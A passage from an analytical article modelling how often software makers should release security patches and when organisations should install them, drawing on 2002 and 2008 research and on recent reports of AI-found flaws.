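The better measure depends on how selective attackers are. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that attackers have used only 1.3% of the flaws found with AI, the same share as for other flaws. If attackers keep ignoring nearly all flaws, the few they use will seldom be open at the same time, and the average exposure per fix works reasonably well. If exploits become so easy to make that attackers can use whatever is open that week, the share of exposed days is better. Closed-source software makers would then have a good reason to keep long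 intervals until their customers install updates faster.

### What each extra release costs

A company with 1,000 employees loses about 167 hours of work if an update makes everyone restart for ten minutes during the day. If testing each update takes its administrators another 16 hours, going from a release every four weeks to one every week adds 39 releases a year, which take up about 7,100 hours of staff time.

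Suppose a successful attack would stop everyone's work for two weeks, a loss of 80,000 hours, and that the risk of attack is proportional to the average exposure per fix. For open code, weekly releases cut the exposure from 20.5 days to 10, which removes about half the risk. They save at least as much working time as they use only if the company had at least a 17% chance a year of being attacked this way under the monthly schedule. If the machines restart overnight and only testing takes working time, a 1.5% chance is enough. Moving from one release a week to two is worthwhile only if the chance under the monthly schedule was at least 12%, even with overnight restarts.

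If the company loses *k* hours to each release and *v* hours a year to each day of average exposure, its yearly loss from releasing every *T* days is 365*k*/*T* + *vT*/2 hours, plus a part that the interval doesn't affect. This loss is smallest when *T* is the square root of 730*k*/*v*. At a 10% yearly chance of attack, the best interval for this company is about 18 days with daytime restarts and five or six with overnight ones.

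Because of the square root, the best interval changes more slowly than the threat. The US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, about twice the pace of 2025, according to The Next Web. If attackers use the same share of flaws as before, doubling the number of flaws doubles the harm from each day of exposure and shortens the best interval by about 30%. The threat would have to quadruple to justify halving the interval.

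Releasing more often doesn't by itself add faulty changes, since each change ships only once, but shorter testing might. With overnight restarts and a 10% yearly chance of attack, weekly releases save this company about 3,500 hours a year compared with monthly ones. One additional faulty update that stopped everyone for half a day would waste 4,000 hours, more than the yearly saving.

Update fatigue may also lengthen the install lag, and Google told Help Net Security that users have "understandable reasons" to put off restarting Chrome. For open code, switching from monthly to weekly releases no longer reduces exposure if the install lag grows from 7 days to 17.5, and switching from one release a week to two no longer does so if the lag grows from 7 days to 8.75.

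For closed code, the margin is much smaller. At Chrome's old rediscovery rate of 0.22% a day, going from monthly to weekly releases cuts exposure by about six and a half hours per fix, so the switch does more harm than good if it lengthens the install lag by more than that. At 3.3% a day, the reduction is a little over three days.

### A model of when to install, from 2002

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) considers when an administrator should install a patch. Waiting makes it more likely that other people have already run into any fault in the patch, but the chance of a break-in also rises as attack tools spread. The paper's rule is to install on the first day when the chance that the patch is bad is no greater than *C* times the chance of a break-in, where *C* is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the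 cost of recovering from a bad patch.

Beattie and colleagues estimated the chance of a bad patch using 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch to judge. Makers had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or 18%. The makers took a median of 17.5 days to announce the problem, and in one case 500. New problems came to light more slowly after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues advised administrators who couldn't estimate their own risk to wait about 10 or 30 days before installing a patch.

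They assumed that the best day to patch is the one on which the two risks are equal. That day makes the larger risk as small as possible, but it doesn't necessarily minimise their total. To minimise the total, an administrator should keep waiting only while another day reduces the expected loss from bad patches by more than it increases the expected loss from break-ins. In the 2002 data, waiting 17.5 days would have cut the chance of a bad patch from 18% to 9%, about half a percentage point a day. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a break-in rises by less than 0.05 percentage points a day, or one in 2,000.

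AI has mainly changed the assumption about how the chance of a break-in grows over time. Beattie and colleagues drew on a study showing that attacks peaked long after the patch, once easy-to-use tools existed. A model that builds an exploit in hours can move much of that risk into the first days, before people have found the faults in the patch. Beattie and colleagues also measured time from the patch's release, though they noted that knowledge of the flaw might spread earlier. For open code, that gap now matters because reading every change takes little effort.

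They joked in a footnote that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it, since nobody would then be first to find the faults. Staged rollouts have largely solved that problem without AI, because the software's maker now decides who gets each release first.

### When the maker and the customer keep different schedules

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management*, modelled a software maker that chooses how often to release patches and a firm that chooses how often to install them. They found that the total loss to both is smallest when the two schedules are synchronised. When each side minimises only its own costs, the schedules may not match. The maker can correct this by paying part of the firm's patching costs. Holding the maker liable for damage doesn't work unless the schedules already match.

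More frequent releases of a closed-source program can increase exposure if customers don't also install more often. Suppose the maker moves from monthly to weekly releases, but a customer installs only every fourth one. The fixes in the three skipped releases become public 7, 14 or 21 days before the release the customer installs. When an exploit took 30 days to build, this did no harm, because the customer had every fix within 28 days. If an exploit takes half a day, the average exposure per fix in the exposure model rises from 6.5 days to 17. For open code, the average stays at 20.5 days because the fixes were already public.

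AI has therefore made the mismatch that Cavusoglu and colleagues studied much more expensive and strengthened the case for their remedy. Microsoft's hotpatches are a kind of cost sharing, since Microsoft does extra engineering so that customers lose less work to restarts.

The same arithmetic applies to weekly Windows releases. If attackers discover 1% of waiting flaws a day, customers who install every weekly release are exposed for about 1.1 fewer days per fix, and customers who stay on a monthly schedule are exposed for about 9.4 more. Average exposure falls only if no more than about one customer in nine stays monthly. If attackers discover 3.3% a day, the limit rises to about three in ten. In Microsoft's sample, more than half of company devices had not installed an update two weeks after its release.
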